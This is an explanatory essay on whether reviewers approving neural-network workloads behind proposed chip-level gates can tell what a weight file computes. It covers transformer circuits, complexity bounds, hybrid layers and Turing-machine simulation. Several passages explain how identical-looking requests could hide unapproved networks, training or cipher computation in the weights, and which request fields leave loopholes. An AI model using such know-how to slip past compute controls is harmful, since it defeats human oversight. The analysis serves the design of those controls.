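# Programs Hidden in Transformer Weights and the Approval of Neural-Network Workloads

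## Setting out what a request to run a network contains

A neural network arrives at a computer as code and a file of numbers called weights. The code is a short program that multiplies grids of numbers together, adds the results and applies a few simple functions, always in the same order. The weights fill those grids. The code for a large language model is a few hundred lines long and changes little between models. The model's billions of weights determine what the code computes.

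That split is a problem for anyone who has to approve computing jobs. Some proposals for controlling powerful AI would put a workload gate on the chips that run it, a hardware or software check that will not start a job without an approval or a proof. A reviewer then has to decide which jobs may pass. The reviewer can read an ordinary program to make that decision, but reading the code helps very little when the job is to run a network.

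### How a transformer works

The transformer is the standard design for large language models. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the previous ones by giving each possible next word a probability. In practice the units are tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For example, one German sentence in the book has 12 words and 27 tokens.

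The code first replaces each token with an embedding, a list of *d* numbers that it looks up in a table of weights, and mixes in the token's position. In the original transformer of 2017, *d* was 512. Each position in the text then has its own running list of *d* numbers, which researchers call the residual stream. Each later component reads this list, computes something and adds the result back.

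Two kinds of component take turns. Attention moves information between positions. For the list $x_i$ at position $i$, the code multiplies by three weight matrices to get a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$. It then compares the query with the key at every position up to and including $i$:

$$\alpha_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right), \qquad \mathrm{head}_i = \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij}\, v_j$$

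Here $d_k$ is the length of the query and key lists, and softmax turns a list of scores into positive shares that add up to one. Position $i$ receives a weighted average of earlier values, with most of the weight on positions whose keys match its query. In Jurafsky and Martin's example, "The chicken didn't cross the road because it was too tired", the position holding "it" can pick up information from "chicken" in this way. Several such heads run in parallel, and one more matrix combines their outputs into a list of length $d$.

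The feed-forward layer works on each position alone:

$$\mathrm{FFN}(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(xW_1 + b_1)\,W_2 + b_2$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. An attention layer and a feed-forward layer, plus steps that keep the numbers in a reasonable range, make up one block, and models stack from 12 to 96 or more blocks. After the last block, a final matrix and a softmax produce a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Running this whole sequence once is called a forward pass. A single block of the 2017 model has about 3.1 million weights, and the few lines of code that use them would be the same if the weights had different values.

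Changing very few weights can make the code compute something else. For example, the feed-forward formula can take two inputs, each 0 or 1, with $W_1$ and $b_1$ chosen so that the intermediate values are $h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2)$ and $h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1)$. With $b_2 = 0$, the output is $a h_1 + b h_2$, where $a$ and $b$ are the two numbers in $W_2$.

| Inputs | a = 1, b = −2 | a = 0, b = 1 | a = 1, b = −1 |
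|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 or 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The first pair of weights tests whether exactly one input is 1, the second whether both are, and the third whether at least one is. The first two results are also the sum digit and the carry digit when adding two binary digits, so a person could build an adder by setting weights by hand. Weights usually come from training instead, which adjusts them step by step until the outputs fit a set of examples. MIT's Poggio Lab describes training as writing a program into the network, with the training algorithm as the programmer. The comparison is partly fair, but training doesn't produce a readable listing of the program.

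### From one prediction to a running program

A forward pass yields one set of probabilities for the next token. To produce text, software around the network repeatedly picks a token, appends it to the input and runs the network again, a process called the decoding loop. Given "So long and thanks for", the textbook's example model assigns "all" a probability of 0.44. With "all" appended, it assigns "the" a probability of 0.77. Because each generated token becomes input to the next pass, the text can also serve as working memory, as in a model's chain of thought (the intermediate tokens it generates before an answer).

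Computer scientists judge what such a loop could compute by comparing it with a Turing machine, the standard abstract computer. A Turing machine has a tape divided into squares, a head that reads and writes one square at a time, and a finite set of internal states. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines* explains that the current state and the symbol under the head determine which symbol the machine prints, whether the head moves one square left, moves one square right or stays put, and which state the machine enters next. A program is a finite list of rules with five parts each (state, symbol read, symbol printed, move, next state). The decoding loop is similar in that it repeatedly applies one unchanging rule to a growing strip of symbols.

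An interpreter, such as Python's, is a fixed program that runs other programs it receives as input, so a reviewer who fully understands the interpreter still doesn't know which programs it will run. Turing had the idea in the 1930s with his universal machine, which simulates another machine by reading that machine's table from its tape. *Turing on Computation, Memory and Behavior* describes this table as "exactly on a par with stored programs today". Transformers can be interpreters too. Christos Tzamos showed this with a seven-layer transformer that runs WebAssembly, a low-level code format, and *Loom* (2026) describes it.

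### The proposal for proof-checking hardware

The reviewer's question matters partly because some people plan to restrict which programs chips can run. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, argue for the strictest kind of restriction, in which powerful hardware runs a program only if the program comes with a machine-checkable proof that it meets a formal specification.

George Necula and Peter Lee described proof-carrying code in 1996, using the example of a packet filter, a small program that a user gives to the core of an operating system to sort network traffic. A bad filter could corrupt the whole machine, so the operating system publishes a rule, such as that a filter may access only the packet and its own scratch area. The filter's author attaches a proof that the code obeys the rule, and the system checks the proof once, before loading the filter. If someone tampers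 with the code or the proof, either the check fails or the altered code still obeys the rule.

Tegmark and Omohundro extend this from memory rules to safety in general. They define a provable contract as secure hardware that controls an action by first checking that it complies with a formal specification. Their examples include a lock that opens only for the correct key, a plane that will not fly into buildings and a GPU (the type of chip that runs most AI) that will not run code without a proof. In their scenario about a terrorist group making a virus, data-centre GPUs run no AI program without a safety certificate, and DNA synthesis machines are restricted in the same way.

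Proofs are appealing largely because they are easy to check. Finding one may take an enormous search, but Tegmark and Omohundro point to a checker of only 300 lines of Python that verifies proofs across mainstream mathematics. As long as people control the checker, the reviewer doesn't have to trust whoever wrote the program, even if it was a superhuman AI. Tegmark and Omohundro also argue from Gödel's completeness theorem that if a safety property of a finite machine has no proof, then some way of violating it exists, and a capable adversary may find it. That inference is sound for the machine as the specification models it, but it gives no protection if the specification is wrong. Cryptography has a long record of correct security proofs built on the wrong definition of security.

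Some of the parts were available in 2023. Apple and Intel sold chips with protected areas for keys and sensitive code, and an operating-system kernel, seL4, had formal proofs of its properties, though producing it took great effort. The two acknowledged that other parts were missing. They listed a rigorous framework for provably compliant hardware among the open problems, and they had no AI that could verify code without human help. In a later essay, *Regulating AGI*, Omohundro wrote that AI systems were only just gaining the ability to generate the needed proofs. The GPU that checks a safety proof before running an AI program is still a proposal. A gate that checks for a reviewer's digital signature needs far less invention, and provable contracts as the two define them can check signatures as well as proofs.

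Tegmark and Omohundro expect the approved programs to be ordinary code rather than neural networks, because the insides of a language model look too messy to verify. A network would learn a task, and other tools would then extract its method as code. Tegmark (2023) gave a toy example in his talk *Provably Safe AI*. He and Ziming Liu trained a small network to add binary numbers, an automated tool turned the result into Python, and a proof in a verification language then showed that the code adds any two numbers correctly. Nobody has done the same for large language models, which are what customers want to run. A gate in front of today's data centres would therefore receive requests to run networks, with no proof about their behaviour attached.

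### A sample request

Suppose a hospital group wants to summarise discharge letters on GPUs behind such a gate. It files this:

| Line | Entry |
|---|---|
| Code | One inference program, identified by its hash, with no training routines |
| Architecture settings | 32 blocks; *d* = 4,096; 32 attention heads; feed-forward width 16,384; vocabulary of 128,000 tokens |
| Weight file | One file of about 15 gigabytes, identified by its hash |
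| Precision | bfloat16, a format with 16 bits per number |
| Inputs | One fixed system prompt and one letter, at most 8,000 tokens together |
| Token limit | 1,000 generated tokens per letter; 20,000 letters a day |
| Tools and memory | No tools; nothing carried over from one letter to the next |

A hash is a short cryptographic fingerprint of a file. Change one bit of the file and the fingerprint changes.

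If the code line were blank, the hospital could run any program, with or without a network in it. Filling in the line restricts what can run. An inference program only reads the weights, whereas training needs extra routines that calculate how each weight should change and write the new values back. A competent reviewer can confirm that those routines are absent. The gate could also require a proof in the 1996 style that the code never touches memory outside its own area. But that proof would hold for every weight file of the right shape, so it could not help anyone choose between them.

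The architecture settings determine the size of the job. Each block holds about 201 million weights, so 32 blocks hold 6.4 billion. The tables that convert tokens to vectors and back bring the total to 7.5 billion, which at two bytes each gives the 15 gigabytes on the next line. If the hospital leaves the settings out, the reviewer can recover most of them from the shapes of the matrices in the weight file, but not the number of heads, because a query matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 divides equally well into 32 heads of 128 columns or 64 heads of 64. The file loads without an error either way, but the outputs differ.

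The next line gives the hash of the weight file. A model's name is not enough, since anyone can save different weights under the same name. The line also has to cover every weight file the code loads, including small ones. In *Program-as-Weights* (2026), a compiler turns a function (the sort of fuzzy task people now write prompts for) into a small neural file that runs on a fixed model of 0.6 billion parameters. This product is useful and innocent, but an approval that named only the fixed model would leave out the file that determines which task the model performs.

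The precision at which a network runs can determine whether weights that carry out exact arithmetic work correctly. In bfloat16, whole numbers are exact only up to 256, and 257 rounds to 256. Such rounding rarely matters for ordinary text, though it occasionally changes a close choice between two tokens. *LM2 Compiling a Language Model into Another Model Weights* (2026) embeds the calculations of one trained network in the weights of another model. This required choosing the inner network's layer widths and connections to keep those calculations exact in the host's number format. A reviewer who tests the hospital's file at one precision therefore can't assume that the results hold at another. A request may also need to list more than one precision, since one configuration in *A CPU Inside an LLM* (2026) stores the language weights in 4 bits and an added circuit in 32.

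Jurafsky and Martin note that a prompt changes only the context and the network's internal values, not the weights. The hash therefore stays the same whatever text goes in. If the input line is left open, a network that only summarises may summarise the wrong documents, but one that works as an interpreter will run whatever program the writer of the input chooses. The entry has to include the system prompt, which is the standing instruction that the operator's software places before each user's text.

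The token limit caps the number of forward passes. At the stated rates, the hospital generates at most 20 million tokens a day. Without a cap, one letter could start a run of any length, using the generated text as working memory, and the reviewer would have no upper bound on the amount of computation.

Tools are programs outside the network, usually a Python interpreter, that the surrounding software runs when the network generates a request for them. Approving an interpreter also approves whatever Python code the model writes, which makes careful review of the request's code line pointless. Memory between runs can turn 20,000 short runs into one long one, if the software may save notes after one letter and feed them in with the next. A "no tools" entry is useful, but it does not rule out exact calculation. *A CPU Inside an LLM* compiles digital circuits into a pretrained model's weights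 and stores them in a standard weight file. It lists as one advantage that the result can run where the rules forbid arbitrary outside code.

### What the reviewer wants to keep out

Disallowed computation means any work a run performs that its approval does not cover, whether or not the work shows in the output. For example, the hospital's GPUs might carry out a training run without the required licence, run a second, unapproved model inside or alongside the approved one, or do an unrelated calculation, such as a search for someone's encryption key.

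Banned workloads differ in how well a specification could describe them. A key search has a mathematical description, at least for a given cipher. The terms "unlicensed" and "unapproved" have none because they refer to paperwork, and the same multiplications become lawful once a licence is granted. Before anyone could ask for a proof that such work is absent, someone would have to restate the ban as a property of the computation, and it is not obvious how to do that for "a model we have not approved".

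Suppose a second request arrives with identical code, settings, precision and limits, and a weight file of the same size. Only the file's 64-character hash differs. With the first file, the code might summarise letters. With the second, it might summarise them equally well while also running another network. The reviewer has only the hashes to tell the requests apart, and a hash identifies a file without describing what it does.

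## Bounding what one forward pass can compute

A single forward pass of a transformer cannot simulate every Turing machine. Some Turing machines run for millions of steps and some never stop, but a pass through the hospital's network always ends after 32 blocks. Transformers are often called Turing-complete, meaning that they can simulate every Turing machine given enough time and memory. The proofs of this claim concern networks that run repeatedly on their own output, and the early ones also assumed numbers of unlimited precision, as Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) point out in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*.

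One pass can still compute a lot, because the weights can hold any circuit that fits the network's depth and width. A circuit here is a set of gates connected by wires, none of which lead back to an earlier gate. Each gate takes some bits as input and outputs one bit. The circuit's size is the number of gates, and its depth is the longest path from an input to the output.

### Building gates from ReLU units

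A threshold gate counts how many of its inputs are 1 and compares the count with a fixed number *t*. With *m* inputs, a gate that tests for at least *m* ones is AND, and a gate that tests for at least one is OR. NOT is 1 − *x*, which can be computed with a weight of −1 and a bias of 1. Threshold gates are therefore enough to build any circuit.

Two ReLU units make one threshold gate. For a whole number *z*,

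$$[z \ge t] = \mathrm{ReLU}(z - t + 1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(z - t)$$

where the bracket is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Below *t*, both terms are zero. At *t*, the first is 1 and the second is 0. Above *t*, both grow at the same rate and the difference stays at 1. *Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs* (2026) uses this kind of construction to show that ReLU networks are at least as powerful as threshold circuits.

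The formula needs whole numbers. If rounding turns a *z* of 2 into 1.9, the test for "at least 2" gives 0.9, and the error passes on to the next gate. The steeper version ReLU(2(*z* − *t*) + 1.5) − ReLU(2(*z* − *t*) + 0.5) removes the error, giving exactly 0 or 1 as long as *z* is within 0.25 of a whole number. Someone who sets the weights by hand can therefore stop small errors from building up over many layers.

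The earlier example of hand-set weights added two bits. Adding longer numbers requires a full adder, which takes three bits: one digit from each number and the carry from the column to the right. Let *z* be their sum. The new carry is 1 when *z* is at least 2 and 0 otherwise, and the sum digit is [*z* ≥ 1] − [*z* ≥ 2] + [*z* ≥ 3].

| z | z ≥ 1 | z ≥ 2 | z ≥ 3 | Carry | Sum digit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
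| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In every row, twice the carry plus the sum digit equals *z*. Three tests would take six units, but two are duplicates and ReLU(*z* − 3) is always zero here, so three units are enough. With $h_0 = \mathrm{ReLU}(z)$, $h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(z-1)$ and $h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(z-2)$, the carry is $h_1 - h_2$ and the sum digit is $h_0 - 2h_1 + 2h_2$.

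In a larger circuit, each level of gates takes one feed-forward layer and each gate takes about two hidden units, so a circuit with depth *D* and *S* gates needs *D* layers and roughly 2*S* units in total. The residual stream can carry results to later levels that need them. If the input bits are at different positions in the text, attention has to bring them together first. In the hospital's network, a feed-forward layer has 16,384 hidden units, enough for 8,192 threshold gates at each position, though their results also have to fit into a list of 4,096 numbers.

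A designer can often reduce depth by using more width and precision. Adding two 32-bit numbers column by column takes 32 full adders in a row, one per layer, which would use every block the hospital has. But the carry out of the lowest *i* columns is 1 exactly when the lowest *i* bits of the two numbers add up to at least $2^i$, which a single threshold test on a weighted sum can check. One layer of 64 units can therefore compute all 32 carries, and a second layer of about 96 units can compute the digits. However, the sums can reach almost $2^{33}$, and bfloat16 can represent every integer only up to 256. Handling seven columns at a time keeps every sum at 255 or below and takes six layers.

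These counts assume a plain ReLU layer. Real models rescale the numbers between layers, and many replace ReLU with a different function. These differences make the construction more complicated but still possible. *A CPU Inside an LLM* reports five-bit majority and parity circuits, all correct, in the weights of pretrained models.

### The upper bound on one pass

A single circuit has a fixed number of inputs, so theorists represent an algorithm as a family of circuits, one for each input length *n*. TC0 is the set of problems that a family of threshold circuits can solve with constant depth and polynomial size. Constant depth means the number of levels stays the same as the input gets longer, and polynomial size means the number of gates grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*. Each gate may read any number of inputs.

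The definition usually adds a condition called uniformity, which requires one simple program that can print the circuit for any *n*. Without it, a family of circuits could solve problems that no computer can, such as deciding whether the *n*th Turing machine ever halts, because each circuit could have the correct answer wired in.

Merrill and Sabharwal proved that a transformer with a fixed number of layers lies in uniform TC0 if its precision is logarithmic, meaning the data at each position takes at most *c* log *n* bits for some constant *c*. Each position can then store the number of another position but not the whole text.

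Their proof replaces each part of the network with a small circuit. Any function of *c* log *n* bits has a circuit of depth 3 that is really a lookup table, with one AND gate for each possible input and one OR gate for each output bit. There are $2^{c \log n} = n^c$ possible inputs, which is polynomial in *n*. One such table computes the embedding. In each layer, a table computes the attention score for every pair of positions, a second one multiplies each value by its share, and a third combines the heads and applies the feed-forward step. The layer also has to add up *n* numbers twice, once for the total of the scores and once for the weighted average, and threshold circuits can do that in some constant depth $d_\oplus$. For a transformer with *d* layers, the total depth is

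$$3 + (9 + 2d_\oplus)\,d$$

The length of the text does not appear in the formula. For the hospital's 32 blocks it gives $291 + 64\,d_\oplus$, whether the letter has 100 tokens or 8,000.

More precision does not remove this limit. In *Transformers in DLOGTIME-Uniform TC0*, Chiang (2024) proved the same bound for softmax attention with polynomially many bits per number. He also proved it without rounding for a form of hardmax attention, an idealised version that reads only the best-matching positions and, in this form, averages any that tie.

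Lower precision makes the limit tighter. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, a survey by Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), reports that transformers with a fixed number of bits per number can compute only what is in AC0, which is TC0 without the counting gates. AC0 circuits provably cannot tell whether most of their inputs are 1 once the input is long enough. Both bounds are nearly tight, because transformers whose width may grow with the input can solve everything in AC0 at fixed precision and everything in TC0 at logarithmic precision. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues, 2026) uses an exact match between one fixed-precision, fixed-width transformer model and a small logic. Formulas in this logic can combine statements with "and" and "not" and can express that something held at an earlier position, but they can't count without limit.

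TC0 is still a large class. Chiang's proof relies on it containing addition, multiplication and division of very long whole numbers, as well as the product of *n* such numbers. The bound therefore does not rule out exact arithmetic in one pass.

As far as anyone knows, TC0 excludes work that has to happen in order. All positions in a layer compute at the same time, so none can use another's result from that layer. A longer text adds parallel work but no layers. If step 5,000 of a task needs the result of step 4,999, and nobody knows a shortcut, the network runs out of layers. Merrill and Sabharwal call this the parallelism tradeoff, because the same property makes transformers fast to train on GPUs.

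### Problems believed to be out of reach

The standard example of sequential work is state tracking, which means following how a situation changes over a list of moves. *Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the shell game, in which someone repeatedly swaps two of five objects and the player must say where each one ended up. The same problem comes up when reading code with many lines like "a, c = c, e".

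The shell game is among the hardest problems in NC1, the class of problems that circuits with two-input gates can solve in depth proportional to log *n*. Evaluating a Boolean formula is equally hard. Chiang's example is (0 ∧ ¬1) ∨ (¬0 ∧ 1). A transformer can check that the brackets in such formulas match, but working out whether the formula is true is beyond one pass for long formulas, unless TC0 and NC1 turn out to be the same class. Harder problems rest on weaker assumptions:

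| Problem, for inputs of any length | Out of reach of one pass if |
|---|---|
| Shell game with five objects; evaluating a Boolean formula | TC0 ≠ NC1 |
| Finding whether a path connects two points in a directed graph | TC0 ≠ NL |
| Checking whether a set of if-then rules is consistent | TC0 ≠ P |
| Finding whether any true/false assignment satisfies a logical formula | TC0 ≠ NP |

NL is the class of problems that a nondeterministic machine can solve with very little memory. P contains the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time, and NP contains those whose solutions an ordinary computer can check in polynomial time. Each class in the right-hand column contains the ones above it, so the assumptions get safer further down the table.

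Nobody had proved any of these four by the summer of 2026. Kolaitis and Sengupta listed TC0 = P as an open question in August, and *Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs* noted in June that strong lower bounds had not been proved even for threshold circuits of depth three. AI systems have since settled some related questions. As Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) explains, an Anthropic proof from November shows that computing the permanent of a matrix (the determinant without its minus signs) takes more than polynomially many additions and multiplications. But the proof covers only circuits that do algebra on numbers, so it leaves open whether a Boolean circuit could compute the permanent faster.

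For the permanent, though, one pass has a limit that can be proved without any assumption. Merrill and Sabharwal mention that Eric Allender proved in 1999 that the permanent lies outside TC0 under the strictest form of uniformity. Their own theorem used a looser form, so they still needed an assumption, but Chiang's later theorem uses the strict form. Together, Allender's and Chiang's results mean that no fixed transformer can compute every digit of the permanent in one pass for matrices of every size.

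The other entries are well-supported guesses. Most complexity theorists expect them to hold, but a similar expectation failed in 2026. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, says his confidence in P ≠ NP fell from 97% to 95% because OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the exponential time hypothesis, a widely used conjecture about how long it takes to solve logical formulas. The November proof about the permanent raised his confidence to 96%. Another surprise of this kind could change the list of problems outside TC0, but not the result that one pass stays within TC0, which is a theorem.

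### Growing inputs and one fixed input size

These limits all concern inputs that grow without bound while the network stays fixed. The hospital's request allows at most 8,000 tokens, and Kolaitis and Sengupta note that every real model has some maximum, such as 256,000 tokens. Merrill and Sabharwal warn that their results do not rule out practical transformers solving hard problems when *n* is small.

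The gap is enormous for a real model. Each position in the hospital's network holds 4,096 numbers of 16 bits, or 65,536 bits. The lookup tables in the proof have one gate for every possible setting of those bits, so they contain at least $2^{65{,}536}$ gates. This size is polynomial under the theorem because *c* is a constant, but a circuit that large is no help in analyzing an 8,000-token run.

The shell game shows how far apart the two questions can be. One can write the effect of a list of swaps as a 5 × 5 grid of zeros and ones, and combine two grids *A* and *B* into a grid *C* for the joint effect with

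$$C_{ik} = \sum_{j=1}^{5} \mathrm{ReLU}(A_{ij} + B_{jk} - 1)$$

which takes 125 hidden units. In the first block, each position fetches the grid from one position back and combines it with its own. In the second block it fetches from two positions back, then four, then eight. After 13 blocks, the last position has the combined effect of up to 8,192 swaps. Given attention precise enough to pick out a single position, the hospital's network has room for this more than twice over. The same method would run out of blocks only beyond four billion swaps. So "transformers cannot track state" is probably true of unlimited inputs and false of a discharge letter.

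The influence of a single token has the same gap between theory and practice. Qiao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents*, prove that changing one token (other than the last) in a text of length *n* can shift the output of a transformer with *L* layers by at most

$$C\,\frac{(\ln n)^{L-1}}{n}$$

where *C* depends only on the network. This goes to zero as the text grows, so a fixed network eventually can't respond clearly to a single changed digit. With 32 layers, however, the expression keeps rising until *n* is about 29 trillion tokens. At 8,000 tokens it is no constraint.

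A large enough network can compute any function of a fixed number of input bits. For an input pattern *p* with *m* ones, a hidden unit can add the inputs that should be 1, subtract the inputs that should be 0, and subtract *m* − 1. After ReLU, the result is 1 for *p* and 0 for every other pattern. With one such unit per pattern, the second weight matrix only has to contain the function's output for each pattern. The hospital's feed-forward layers have 16,384 units, or $2^{14}$, so a single layer can compute any function of 14 bits.

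Tables like this soon become too large, since each extra input bit doubles them. The size of the weight file also limits what the network can compute, however clever the design. The file's 15 gigabytes are 120 billion bits, so it can take at most $2^{120\text{ billion}}$ values. There are $2^{2^{37}}$ yes-or-no functions of 37 bits, and $2^{37}$ is about 137 billion, so this network cannot compute some of these functions at any setting of its weights.

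Unfortunately, the functions that a reviewer cares about tend to have small circuits. AES, the most widely used cipher, encrypts 128 bits at a time, in ten rounds if it uses its shortest key. Each round replaces 16 bytes using a fixed table of 256 entries, then sets each bit to the exclusive or of at most eight others, including one from the key. The tables take 16 × 256 = 4,096 hidden units in one layer. The exclusive ors take at most 1,024 in the next, because one layer can compute whether the number of ones among eight bits is odd. Adding one layer at the start to mix in the key makes 21 layers in total. Preparing the key for each round takes some extra units in the same layers. By this rough count, which ignores the rescaling between layers, AES fits easily into one pass of a 32-block network.

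Even with a fixed input size, the number of layers limits what one pass can compute. Password-hashing schemes, for example, run a hash function many thousands of times in a row because nobody knows how to skip ahead. No known method would fit those steps into 32 blocks. This limit applies only to a single pass, and the decoding loop runs another 32 blocks for every token.

Evidence from trained models can mislead a reviewer about what one forward pass can compute. Yang and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment in which models with 50 million to 3 billion parameters learned to add 15-digit numbers but failed on 20-digit ones, although addition is well within TC0. The failure reflects what the models learned in training, and someone who computes the weights from a circuit doesn't depend on training.

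### Recurrent layers in hybrid models

Many models from 2025 and 2026 are hybrids, in which recurrent layers replace most of the attention layers. A recurrent layer keeps a grid of numbers called the state and updates it at each token in order. The number of updates grows with the length of the text, so the constant-depth argument no longer covers the whole network.

Olmo Hybrid, a model with 7 billion parameters from the Allen Institute for AI, has three recurrent layers for every attention layer. The recurrent layers use a design called Gated DeltaNet, and Merrill, Li and their co-authors give the update as

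$$S_t = \alpha_t\, S_{t-1}\left(I - 2\beta_t k_t k_t^\top\right) + v_t k_t^\top$$

Here $S_t$ is the state after token *t*, *I* is the identity matrix, $k_t$ and $v_t$ are the key and value, and $\alpha_t$ and $\beta_t$ are numbers between 0 and 1 that the layer computes from the token. The key always has length 1.

The 2 in front of $\beta_t$ makes a large difference. For the key $(1, -1)/\sqrt{2}$ and $\beta_t$ close to 1, the matrix in brackets is

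$$\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix} \text{ with the 2, and } \begin{pmatrix} \tfrac12 & \tfrac12 \\ \tfrac12 & \tfrac12 \end{pmatrix} \text{ without it.}$$

The first matrix swaps two columns of the state. The second replaces both columns with their average, which erases the difference between them. With the 2, the layer can track the shell game through any number of swaps, one per token, which a transformer cannot do in one pass if TC0 ≠ NC1.

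Recurrent layers are limited too, because their state has a fixed size. In Olmo Hybrid it holds about 550,000 numbers per layer, whereas full attention over 32,000 tokens can look back at 268 million. A purely recurrent model therefore cannot look up an arbitrary item in a long enough list. Merrill and colleagues proved that a model with both kinds of layer can compute more than a model with either kind alone. Their test problem starts with a long list of bits and five variables that each point to a place in the list. After many swaps among the variables, the model has to give the bit that the first variable points to. A hybrid can solve this by tracking the swaps in recurrent layers and then fetching the bit with attention. When they trained small models on the problem, the hybrid stayed accurate as the problem grew, while the pure transformer and the pure recurrent model both got worse,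 as predicted.

The general result depends on padding, which means adding blank tokens after the input to give the network extra positions to work in. With polynomially many blank tokens, transformers can solve exactly the problems in TC0, and these hybrids can solve every problem in NC1, including evaluating Boolean formulas. A network can therefore use blank tokens in a prompt for computation, even though they carry no text.

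The claim that hybrids are stronger also assumes TC0 ≠ NC1. *Provably Shorter Scratchpads in Hybrid DeltaNet-Attention Decoders* (2026) separates hybrids from pure models without that assumption, for constant-precision networks. Constant precision probably makes this easier because it puts ordinary transformers in AC0, where theorists know how to prove lower bounds.

One pass of a hybrid is still not a universal computer, because it does a fixed amount of work per token and then stops. Merrill and colleagues cite a proof that DeltaNet-type recurrent layers stay within the complexity class PNC1, which lies inside polynomial time.

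A reviewer can't tell much about which bound applies from the word "hybrid" in a request. Two older recurrent designs, S4 and Mamba, stay in TC0 like transformers. Qwen3-Next, Kimi Linear and Qwen 3.5 use the newer kind of recurrent layer but without the factor of 2, so they lack the swap. Customers have a practical reason to want the stronger version, since Olmo Hybrid matched its transformer counterpart on MMLU, a standard knowledge test, with 49% fewer training tokens. A reviewer can find the factor by reading the code and its settings, because it is set there rather than in the weights.

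## Adding the decoding loop and external memory

The hospital's software runs the network's 32 blocks 1,000 times to write a 1,000-token summary, and each pass can use the tokens from earlier passes. The loop can therefore provide enough layers for sequential work such as password hashing.

In the shell game, for example, the network can generate a token after each swap to record the current order of the five objects. There are only 120 possible orders, so one token is enough. The next pass applies one more swap to the order in the latest token, however many swaps came before.

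Each token carries little information, though. Attention lets a block reuse what the layers below it computed at earlier positions, but only the token carries a result from the last block back to the first. With a vocabulary of 128,000, a token holds at most 17 bits, so a network that computes one AES encryption per pass would need eight tokens to feed a 128-bit result into the next encryption.

### Simulating a Turing machine token by token

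At each step, a Turing machine only enters a new state, writes one symbol and moves its head, so one token can record the whole step. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (Brösamle and Eckstein, 2026) illustrates this with a machine that rewrites "ab" as "cb", running on the input "aab".

Three working states are enough for such a machine. In the state *scan*, it moves right and switches to *after-a* when it reads an a. In *after-a*, it stays in that state if it reads another a, but if it reads a b, it moves one square left and switches to *fix*. In *fix*, it replaces the a with c, moves right and returns to *scan*. It halts at the first blank.

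| Step | State | Head at cell | Reads | Token generated (new state, symbol written, move) | Tape afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | scan | 0 | a | after-a, a, right | aab |
| 2 | after-a | 1 | a | after-a, a, right | aab |
| 3 | after-a | 2 | b | fix, b, left | aab |
| 4 | fix | 1 | a | scan, c, right | acb |
| 5 | scan | 2 | b | scan, b, right | acb |
| 6 | scan | 3 | blank | halt, blank, stay | acb |

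While the machine runs, the text contains the input and the tokens in the fifth column, but not the tape. Before each step, the network has to recover the symbol under the head from the record of earlier steps.

For step 5, the latest token gives the state, *scan*. The moves so far are right, right, left and right, which puts the head at cell 2. The most recent token to write to cell 2 came from step 3, and it wrote b. The feed-forward layers apply the rule for *scan* and b, and the network generates the fifth token. If no step has written to a cell, it still holds its input letter, or a blank beyond the end of the input. The search must find the most recent write because the machine can overwrite a cell. Cell 1 received an a at step 2 and a c at step 4, and the c belongs in the final output.

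Earlier proofs located the tape head by having an attention head average all earlier moves with equal weight, counting right as 1 and left as −1. The average equals the cell number divided by the number of steps, so a tape head at cell 2 after four steps gives 0.5. This method needs precise fractions. After 1,000 steps, the average is 0.500 for cell 500 and 0.501 for cell 501, and bfloat16 rounds both to 0.5.

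Brösamle and Eckstein avoid such fractions. Their network writes the head position into the text in binary after every *r* steps, where *r* is the number of bits. With two bits, it writes the digits 0 and 1 after step 2 and again after step 4. These digits represent the number 2, with the lowest digit first. A later pass starts from the latest written position and adds the moves made since then, one per layer. It then finds the most recent write to that cell by binary search, which takes another *r* layers because each layer determines one bit of the token's position in the text. The text must be shorter than $2^r$ tokens, so a working network for this example would need more than two bits.

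They also keep every number in the residual stream at −1, 0 or 1. If −1 and 1 stand for the two binary digits, multiplying two addresses digit by digit and adding the results gives *r* when the addresses match and at most *r* − 2 when they don't. This gap lets them replace hardmax attention with ordinary softmax. If the best score in a text of *n* tokens leads all lower scores by β, the softmax shares differ from the hardmax shares by at most

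$$2n\,e^{-\beta}$$

in total. For 9,000 tokens, a lead of 12 brings this down to about 0.11, and larger query and key weights widen the lead. An extra feed-forward layer then resets any value within 0.25 of −1, 0 or 1 to exactly that number, much like the steep threshold gate described earlier. Errors therefore don't build up from layer to layer. The two also wrote code that turns Turing machines into transformers of this kind and checked the results on random machines.

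The hospital's network is probably too shallow for this exact design. A letter and its summary take up to 9,000 tokens, so *r* has to be 14. Finding the head and then the last write takes roughly 28 layers, and the correcting layers double that to 56. Writing out the head position after every step would save almost half of these layers but use more tokens. A designer with a particular program in mind would be unlikely to use a Turing machine, since moving the head by one square takes a whole pass.

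### What the different proofs assume

In papers of 2019 and 2021, Jorge Pérez and colleagues simulated a Turing machine with a transformer, using one decoding step for each step of the machine. Their network had a separate encoder for the input, as the original transformer did, and relied on hardmax attention and on numbers whose precision grows with the length of the run. Merrill and Sabharwal adapted the method to decoder-only networks, the kind used in current language models, in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2024), with small changes to the masking and normalisation.

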